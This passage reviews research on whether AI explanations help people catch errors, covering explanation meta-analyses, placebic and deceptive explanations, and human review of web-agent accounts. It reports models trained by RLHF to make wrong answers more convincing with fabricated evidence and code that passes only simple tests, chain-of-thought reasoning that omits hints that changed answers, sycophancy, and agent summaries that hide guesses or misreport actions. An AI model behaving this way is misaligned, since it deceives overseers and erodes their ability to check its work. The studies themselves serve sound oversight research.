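Researchers ran many experiments with other kinds of explanation before they began testing narratives written by language models. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results and found that explanations had no effect on people's performance compared with AI predictions alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, reports that the meta-analysis covered 44 studies from nine papers. Marusich and colleagues describe the explanations in those studies as based on features or rules, so the meta-analysis doesn't show whether narratives affect performance.

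A larger meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), reached a similar conclusion from 370 results in 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. This evidence is less direct because it mostly compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have differed from the rest in their tasks, participants or AI systems.

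The same researchers later published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents found and read the studies, extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations. But explanations were now associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002).

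The comparison, however, is with people who had no AI at all, so any improvement may come entirely from the prediction and not the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an earlier experiment by members of Marusich's group, found that predictions generally improved people's accuracy but could not establish that explanations improved it further. The researchers pointed out that without a group that saw only predictions, they could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that explanations improve decisions. The same caution applies to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants that compares AI support that includes explanations with no AI support.

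The new result in *AutoAnalysis* is also exploratory. *AutoAnalysis* tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and it warns that experiments with explanations may have had other advantages. The result is a reason to keep testing explanations by language models, but it does not overturn the earlier finding that explanations add little to predictions.

### Whether the reader can check the argument

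The LSAT result may differ from the others because students could check the explanations against the questions. For example, a passage might state that every member of a club owns a bicycle, and the AI might conclude that Ana must be a member because she owns one. If the AI spells out this step, a careful reader can see that it doesn't follow, since people outside the club may own bicycles too. By contrast, a prediction that a student will pass an exam can be wrong even when the reasons given for it are true and seem good. She may never have failed a course and may want to go to university, but still fail the exam.

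Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argued in 2024, according to Mishra and colleagues, that information about an AI's reasoning is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject the answer. The table applies this idea to the main experiments.

| Task | What a reader needs in order to reject a wrong answer | What happened to error-catching with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | The passage, which is on the page, and some skill in logic | Corrections rose from 27.5% to 47.5% |
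| Visual puzzles | The pattern, which is on the page but in pictures | The lowest correction rate of four kinds of support, though not significantly so |
| Used-car prices | Knowledge of what similar cars cost | No significant change (40.0% to 37.7%) |
| Exam results and incomes | The actual outcome, which the facts on the page don't settle | People followed more wrong predictions (exploratory) |
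| Electricity forecasts, judged by language models | The season and recent consumption, both among the inputs | Detection of distorted inputs fell from 30.0% to 15.0% |

The first four rows fit the idea fairly well. The puzzles fit only if it matters whether the explanation takes the same form as the evidence. A student reading about shapes and positions has to work to translate each sentence back into the picture. The explanations of the puzzles may also have been worse. Cohen and colleagues found that the language model had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so they had to give it the numbers.

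The electricity forecasts don't fit this pattern. Explanations made the judges less likely to notice that the consumption was wrong for the season, even though they had all the information they needed to notice it, possibly because the explanations described how the inputs led to the forecast without addressing whether the inputs were correct. A text that readers can check may not help if it draws their attention away from the error.

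Readers also need to be able to judge the evidence they are shown. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They could read the whole review, but people working alone were right only 55% of the time. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people working with it were right 69% of the time, so their involvement made the results worse. When the task was identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task seem to have known when to overrule the AI. Some of the students who benefited from ChatGPT-5's explanations may likewise have been good enough at logic to use them.

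Other results on LSAT questions are a further reason for caution, because they show that people may miss errors even on questions they can check. Students who read expert explanations for the same questions that ChatGPT-5 explained were only seven points more accurate than those who saw the answers alone. Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations from earlier work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues describe, people answering LSAT questions with a language model's help were 4% less accurate than the language model alone.

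Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate a cause, because the LSAT questions and the puzzles differed in the type of task, the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities. A better test would give everyone the same LSAT questions and AI answers. Some participants would read an explanation that sets out each step of the argument, and others would read one that is equally long and confident in tone but leaves out the steps. If only the step-by-step version helped people reject wrong answers, the ability to check the argument would be a much more convincing cause.

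An argument that readers can check also doesn't have to be faithful to be useful. ChatGPT-5's reasons for an LSAT answer may have little to do with how it reached that answer, but a student can still test them against the passage and accept or reject the answer on that basis. This works for judging a single answer, but it wouldn't help someone find out why ChatGPT-5 makes a certain kind of mistake.

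The employee reviewing the refused loan has less evidence to use, because nothing in the applicant's record establishes whether he would repay 750 DM. She can still check the story's facts against the record. But experiments in this area have mostly measured whether people notice a wrong prediction. None of those described here tested how many readers would find a false statement like "their own house" in an explanation when they also had the record.

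## Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can make people follow a system more often without helping them see when they should. Researchers can test for this by comparing how much the explanation increases acceptance of correct outputs and of wrong ones. If acceptance of wrong outputs rises at least as much, the explanation has persuaded people without informing them.

The explanations of used-car advice narrowly passed this test. Those of electricity forecasts failed it, at least when language models were the judges.

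### How persuasion can raise accuracy

Suppose a system is right with probability *p* in a task with two options, and an explanation raises the rate at which a person follows it by *d*, for right and wrong outputs alike. Each extra right output she follows adds a correct decision, and each extra wrong one removes a correct decision. Therefore:

change in accuracy = *p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *d* = *d*(2*p* − 1)

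With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.1, accuracy rises by 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 percentage points. Out of 100 cases, the person follows 7 more of the 70 right outputs and 3 more of the 30 wrong ones. The share of errors she catches falls by 10 points, for example from 50% to 40%.

If an explanation makes people follow a system's right and wrong outputs more often by the same amount, their accuracy rises whenever the system is right more than half the time, even if the explanation contains no information about the case. Accuracy can rise even when the explanation has a larger effect on wrong outputs. If a system is right in 70 of 100 cases, and the explanation leads a person to follow 10 percentage points more of the right outputs and 20 points more of the wrong ones, she gains seven correct decisions but misses six more errors, for a net gain of one correct decision.

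### The defense of persuasion

The same arithmetic is a good argument for persuasive explanations in some settings. People often reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Participants in the used-car experiment, for example, would have done better if they had followed the AI every time. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes explanations that support the AI's answer as an effective remedy when a user's trust is low.

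Someone giving an explanation may also have a legitimate aim other than helping people understand. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) discusses apps that advise people with symptoms on what care to seek. The apps' explanations are meant to make users trust the advice enough to follow it, which reduces the burden on the health system, but users want to know what is causing their symptoms. If the advice is good, a user who follows it because the explanation sounded convincing is still better off.

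This defense fails when the person's job is to catch errors. Persuasion alone can at most make her follow every output, and her accuracy is then *p*, the same as the system's without her. A bank that is satisfied with that accuracy doesn't need an employee to review refusals.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the example, the explanation leads the person to accept seven more right outputs and miss three more errors, so it does more harm than good if missing an error is over 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a right output. And *p* comes from past cases, so it can be wrong for new ones. If a fault in the bank's data reduces the system's accuracy to 40%, the same explanation lowers the person's accuracy by two percentage points, just when the bank most needs her to notice that something is wrong.

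### Text that reassures by being there

A placebic explanation is the simplest case of persuasion without informing, because it contains nothing that can help a reader tell right outputs from wrong ones. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". This empty reason worked about as well as a real one when the person had only a few pages to copy, but no better than giving no reason when the job was longer. Langer and her colleagues proposed that people think carefully about the content of a reason only when something prompts them to.

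GPT-4's remark that the scoring model "notes some risk" is a similarly empty reason.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested placebic explanations with 189 people who chose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Participants practiced on ten problems and saw the right answer after each one. One group saw only the answers. Another also read placebic explanations, for instance that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. A third read "actionable" explanations, for instance that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. All the explanations were short prose passages, not stories. Participants then did ten more problems without help.

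| Explanations during practice | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebic ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that had given the explanations. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown which explanations taught people something. Participants who did better in the test also gave the explanations more credit for helping them, so ratings of helpfulness may partly reflect how well people think they did.

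Shymanski and colleagues had also expected people who read placebic explanations to be more satisfied with the practice section than people who read none. They found no significant difference, and other experiments they summarize had mixed results. In a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations increased trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as real explanations did. Bingjie Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust when people believed a human had written them, but not a machine. In the electricity experiment, language models' confidence rose almost as much with an explanation of the wrong week as with one of the right week. So the mere presence of an explanation can reassure people, but it doesn't always.

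The Social Security experiment can't show whether empty explanations make people accept errors, because the agent's answers were always right. A stricter version would attach empty explanations to both right and wrong answers and measure *d* for each.

Reassurance could also make people check less over time. According to *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025), people who come to trust a language model through facile explanations may ask it for fewer explanations in the future. An employee who had read a hundred smooth stories might stop opening the applicants' records.

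### Reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation can do more damage when it gives specific reasons for a false conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,192 people in the United States in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Each person rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and the person could revise the rating. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the label, and others also read a short explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

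The researchers got reasons for the wrong labels by giving GPT-3 a headline and asking it to complete a sentence such as "This is TRUE because…". They checked and filtered the results, keeping 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. The experiment therefore tested well-chosen deceptive explanations rather than typical ones.

Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations shifted belief further in the wrong direction, by 0.32 points for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones.

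Danry and colleagues also found that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is the claim in the paper's title, but it is less secure. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and people may have had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point closer to the truth but three points away from it.

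Participants were better at resisting explanations that didn't support the label. Participants read, for example, that a headline about expansion plans at Newsmax, a television network, was true because the network supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both reasons could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand. When deceptive explanations had gaps like this, people's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower. This fits the results with law-school questions, where students could check whether each step of an argument followed.

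If an argument is valid but starts from a false claim, the reader needs to know the facts to spot the error. The researchers themselves seem to have made a factual mistake in one of their printed examples. It treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and lists the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. The mistake may affect only the printed example, and the results above concern headlines, not trivia.

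People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they question their first answer, were not significantly better at resisting wrong labels, with or without explanations. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe it when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation.

An explanation for a bank employee could have the same effect without anyone intending to deceive her. GPT-3 was given a conclusion and had to supply reasons for it, and GPT-4 did much the same for the scoring model's prediction. Whenever such a prediction is wrong, the explanation supports a wrong answer.

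### Training a model for approval

Developers can also unintentionally train a language model to be convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Because people reward what looks right, a model can earn higher ratings by being right more often or by making its wrong answers harder to recognize.

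Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small language models. Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

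Each reading model learned from a reward that imitated either people's judgments of similar arguments or general preferences between chatbots' answers. As a stand-in for human judgment, the researchers rewarded the programming model for programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Change in evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
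|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | +15.6 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | +7.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | +14.4 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct. If the share of right outputs had stayed exactly the same, the changes in approval and error rate would be enough to calculate how many more right and wrong outputs evaluators accepted. Suppose they accepted *R* more right outputs and *W* more wrong ones per 100 outputs. Approval then rises by *R* + *W*, and evaluators' errors rise by *W* − *R*, because each extra right output they accept is one they no longer reject by mistake.

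For the first row, these equations give about 11 more wrong outputs accepted and 5 fewer right ones. For the second, they give about 8 more wrong and 1 more right, and for the third, about 14 more wrong and no change in right ones. By the test at the start of this section, all three forms of training made the models' outputs more persuasive but not more informative.

After training, the reading models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing fabricated evidence. In one case, the trained model's argument included made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Evaluators could check the arguments against the passage, but it was typically several thousand words long, too long to read closely in three minutes.

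The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed all of these tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the first test evaluators wrote.

The programming result is less surprising than the reading result, because the reward was a program's success on simple tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The short time limits probably mattered too, although a bank employee may have no more than three minutes to review a refusal.

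In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers that received the top rating to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that training on people's preferences often worsens sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

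A developer would create the same incentive by training a narrator on readers' ratings of how convincing its stories are. The narrator could score higher by explaining wrong refusals more convincingly, and the developer's surveys would show an improvement.

### Reasons that a model leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. As with Genesis, the same system produces both the reasoning and the answer, but the written reasoning can still leave out what changed the answer.

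Researchers can plant a hint to reveal when a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding only that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor. If it discusses only the subject matter, a reader would think the subject matter alone had led to C.

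In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in only 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned them in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports both figures and repeats the test on 12 openly available models with 498 questions, using another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied with the hint.

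| What the hint claimed | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

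The rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or the judge was more lenient. Another way of classifying the same responses raised the average for all models from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young asked each question only once with each hint and once without, so some answers may have changed by chance. That matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which seemed to change only about 11% of answers.

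A more worrying result for an overseer is that the models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers, the part users normally read, than in their reasoning. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. A short text has to omit much of what happens inside a model, so the account may be incomplete rather than false. When given more computation, the models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint could still influence the answer through the written reasoning.

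This is a reasonable objection to calling such reasoning false, but an incomplete explanation can mislead an overseer as much as an invented one if it omits the factor that decided the case. A story about the refused loan could mislead her in this way if it mentioned only the applicant's overdraft when his nationality had decided the outcome.

Explanations can also be useful without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps other language models predict its answers to altered questions:

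simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

It argues that models' explanations do help with such predictions. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the models. But an explanation could improve most predictions and still leave out a rare influence that an overseer needs to know about.

Making an explanation look more human can make it less faithful to how the model reached its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models explain their classifications of texts by editing the words so that the classification would change. When a prompt told the models to identify the words that looked like evidence before editing, their explanations agreed better with human ones and needed smaller edits, but reflected less accurately what had driven the models' decisions. The Frogger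 network's humanlike reasons had a similar appeal.

Researchers have also planted reasons directly in a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), one inserted passage was an instruction to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. These passages changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them. Any other reason a model gave for leaving Einstein out would be a rationalisation.

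Planted hints are an artificial test because researchers know in advance which influence to look for, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it with different arguments each time. Models trained to reason at length do this less, but are still not entirely faithful.

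Training might help. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training made two models substantially better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. But the paper's review of earlier work found no training of this kind that had improved explanations in an entirely new setting, and an overseer would often need explanations for situations nobody had anticipated.

### Persuasion about policy

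Language models are already very good at changing people's opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with human experts in experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

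The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Debaters who returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

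The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted a group's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' impression that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). These correlations don't prove that adding false claims makes a message more persuasive.

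Storytelling gave the human persuaders no clear advantage. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. The comparison groups stories with other techniques, so it doesn't test narrative directly.

An opinion on policy usually has no right answer, so these experiments can't show whether the AI would make people accept a system's wrong outputs more than its right ones. The AI also had instructions to persuade, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The employee reading eight sentences about a loan, by contrast, has a record and a duty to check it. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

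The finding about false claims is more relevant to oversight, because it suggests that an employee can't rely on a feeling that something is wrong to decide which sentences to check. If she has time to check only two of the claims in a story, she should choose the two that matter most to the decision, even if others sound more doubtful.

### When people resist

People sometimes react against attempts to persuade them. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, only neutrally worded explanations significantly increased reliance. A plain style also worked best in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), where 407 people decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, heard an AI assistant argue against it, and then decided again. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but with some people it was warm, tailored its explanations to their situation, or both.

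The assistant was most persuasive when it was neither warm nor tailored. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it less persuasive, but adding both restored the effect. People deferred to the assistant to some extent whatever its style, and those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI relied on it more.

People who resist an overly friendly or exaggerated style can still be persuaded by neutral explanations of wrong outputs. The AI in the policy conversations used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders but changed more opinions. A bank could reasonably tell its narrator to avoid warmth and exaggeration, but the resulting stories might be more persuasive, including when the refusal was wrong.

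## Overseeing agents through accounts of what they did

The story of the refused loan explains one prediction, and the bank employee can read the applicant's whole record in a minute or two. An AI agent, by contrast, may visit a dozen websites or edit many files before it delivers a result. Its user is often doing something else meanwhile and learns what happened mainly from the agent's own account. This account is closer to a story in the strict sense than the loan explanation is.

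### What each layer of an account leaves out

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could check Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser for its user. In one task, the user asks how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. In half of its attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it.

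Magentic-UI reports its work in several layers. The table uses invented wording and prices to show how such a guess could pass through those layers.

| Layer | What it contains | How the guess might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | "Find daily ticket prices for adults and children" |
| Step descriptions | Each action and the reason for it | "No youth price on this page, so I will assume $20" |
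| Screenshots | The browser window at regular intervals | A page with adult prices and no youth price |
| Summary of a group of steps | What several steps achieved | "Collected the daily ticket prices" |
| Final answer | The result and a short summary | "You would save $60" |

If the five-year-old's ticket costs $25, four visits cost $20 more than the agent assumed, and the family would save $80. The agent's guess about the price is easy to see in the step description, but the summary of the group of steps leaves it out, and nothing in the final answer gives the user a reason to look for it. She could read every step description, but participants found the full account wordy and repetitive.

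The other layers have gaps too. The agent writes its plan before it has seen the web pages, so it can't note in the plan that a price is missing. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A screenshot shows only the visible part of a page at one moment. When collecting recipes, Magentic-UI often failed to scroll down to a section whose heading was already on the screen.

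A summary written by the agent can also repeat the agent's mistake. One participant was ordering a Hawaiian pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. A second summary based on that log would have repeated the error, however carefully the agent wrote it. GPT-4 made its mistake about the loan applicant's house while retelling a correct record, but here the record itself was wrong, so the participant could find the error only by checking the cart.

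*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes how the traces of software-engineering agents mix commentary with tool calls, which are commands to other programs, and the results those programs return. Because the results come from outside the language model, they are firmer evidence of what happened than the model's description of them, though they are harder to read. The commentary gives reasons for each step but may leave out what actually influenced the model.

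An account can mislead even when every statement in it is true. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an experiment on how people review finished runs, one agent had to add new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. It read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out the old ones. If it had reported, "I read the existing reviews and then updated the spreadsheet," that would have been true. But most readers would have wrongly assumed that the agent read the reviews to avoid duplicates, because people connect events in a story by purpose.

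### Three tasks at once

The pizza order comes from the first of three experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants in the first experiment knew about AI agents but hadn't used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once, to simulate leaving an agent working and coming back to it. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results measure how well the person and agent did together.

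| Task | Wrong results, among attempts without technical failures or timeouts |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate the savings from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the six aquarium attempts with an estimated youth price, only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right answer. Oversight requires correcting a problem as well as noticing it.

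The count of wrong answers is also lenient. The aquarium charges residents of Washington State a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. The researchers accepted this assumption unless a participant had specified otherwise. Only two people noticed it, one because the agent had asked them about residency and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

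Many participants looked mainly at the final result and went back to the trace only if something seemed wrong. This is efficient when errors are obvious, but a wrong figure can be hard to spot when a saving of $60 looks as plausible as one of $80. Others had doubts but did not act on them. One participant saw that the agent had taken information from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

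Some participants also changed their minds about what they wanted, or accepted an incomplete result. One noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". An overseer is entitled to make that decision, but she can make it only if she knows a recipe is missing.

Everyone in this experiment used the same interface, so it can't show whether a different kind of account would have helped.

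### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

The researchers compared three shorter accounts in their second experiment. The 12 participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Eight of them had taken part in the first experiment.

One account was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. Another, called a citation summary, was a short text that justified the answer and outlined the process, with links to screenshots. The third, a specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had satisfied, and then the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket on a Friday, for example, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for Friday trains. The flowchart kept the order of a story, and the citation summary was a narrative in the loose sense.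 The specification was closer to a checklist and mostly left out the sequence of events.

| Account | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People caught the fewest errors with the account that emphasized process most, and the most errors with the one that emphasized it least. But the evidence for this ranking is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each kind of account also had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification tasks may have been easier to find. People spent over two minutes longer on each answer with the specification, and the extra time alone could have helped them.

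Participants' written justifications are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Half of them gave this reason at least once. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another thought they might have followed a similar process.

The agent's process was often reasonable. A sensible person would also work out the savings on aquarium passes by looking up the ticket prices, multiplying by four and comparing the total with the price of the passes. But a good method can give the wrong answer if one of the prices is a guess. Suppose an agent has a perfect ten-step plan and carries out each step correctly 95% of the time. If any failed step makes the final answer wrong and failures are independent, the chance of a right answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reader who checks only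 the plan can tell that it could work, but not whether the agent carried it out correctly.

Jurors judge a story partly by its plausibility and completeness, and a flowchart of sensible steps has both. The flowchart contains few details that could contradict this story, because the mistakes are in how the steps were carried out, which it doesn't show.

Other participants accepted wrong answers because the summary came with evidence. One said the summary showed support for every criterion they could think of. People sometimes take similar reassurance from placebic explanations, but here the evidence was real and supported only part of the answer. Participants also skipped some screenshots and still believed they had checked thoroughly.

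People still needed to know about the process. One participant caught an error by following the agent's steps and seeing that it had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, as the task required. Some participants felt lost with the specification because they couldn't tell how its items fitted together. Participants went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation summary.

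The specification could also repeat the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand, as a stand-in for software that might do so later, and they followed the agent's trace even where it was wrong. If the trace recorded a requirement as met, they gave it a check mark. But the format could also show what the agent had failed to find. One participant who valued this said that the other two summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any."

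### Errors found faster, and missed with more confidence

For the third experiment, the researchers added a specification to Magentic-UI's ordinary interface. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant part of the trace and the relevant screenshot. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that it had found too little information, and a red cross that it had found a contradiction. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

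The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary one) / standard deviation

*J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate such differences. When participants caught an error, for example, they took an average of 271 seconds with the ordinary interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and *J* is about 0.97, so *g* = 0.97 × (−41 / 62), or roughly −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

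| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence after catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 |
| Confidence after missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

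The saving of 41 seconds applies only to errors that participants caught. Over all the answers, they saved 12 seconds.

Accuracy hardly changed. Participants made 48 judgments with each interface, so the percentages correspond to 35 correct judgments with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that participants accepted all 24 right answers with the new interface, up from 22, but caught 13 of the 24 errors with both. The new interface therefore made no difference to the error-catching rate, which matters most for oversight.

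The new interface made participants' confidence less useful for finding their mistakes. With the ordinary interface, they were much surer when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one (5.05 against 3.64), so a user who rechecked the answers she doubted would have had a fair chance of finding errors she had missed. With the new interface, participants were about equally sure in both cases (4.71 and 4.82), so rechecking the answers they doubted would no longer have helped them find those errors.

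Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may be partly responsible, since they were highly visible and some were wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts of a task that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. If the agent guessed a price, a user who checks that it correctly multiplied the guess by four may become more confident in a wrong total.

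All of these figures are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the time taken to catch an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have saved time. For confidence after a missed error, the interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one. That comparison is also based on only 11 missed errors with each interface. Some people missed several errors, but the formula treats each rating as if it came from a different person, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

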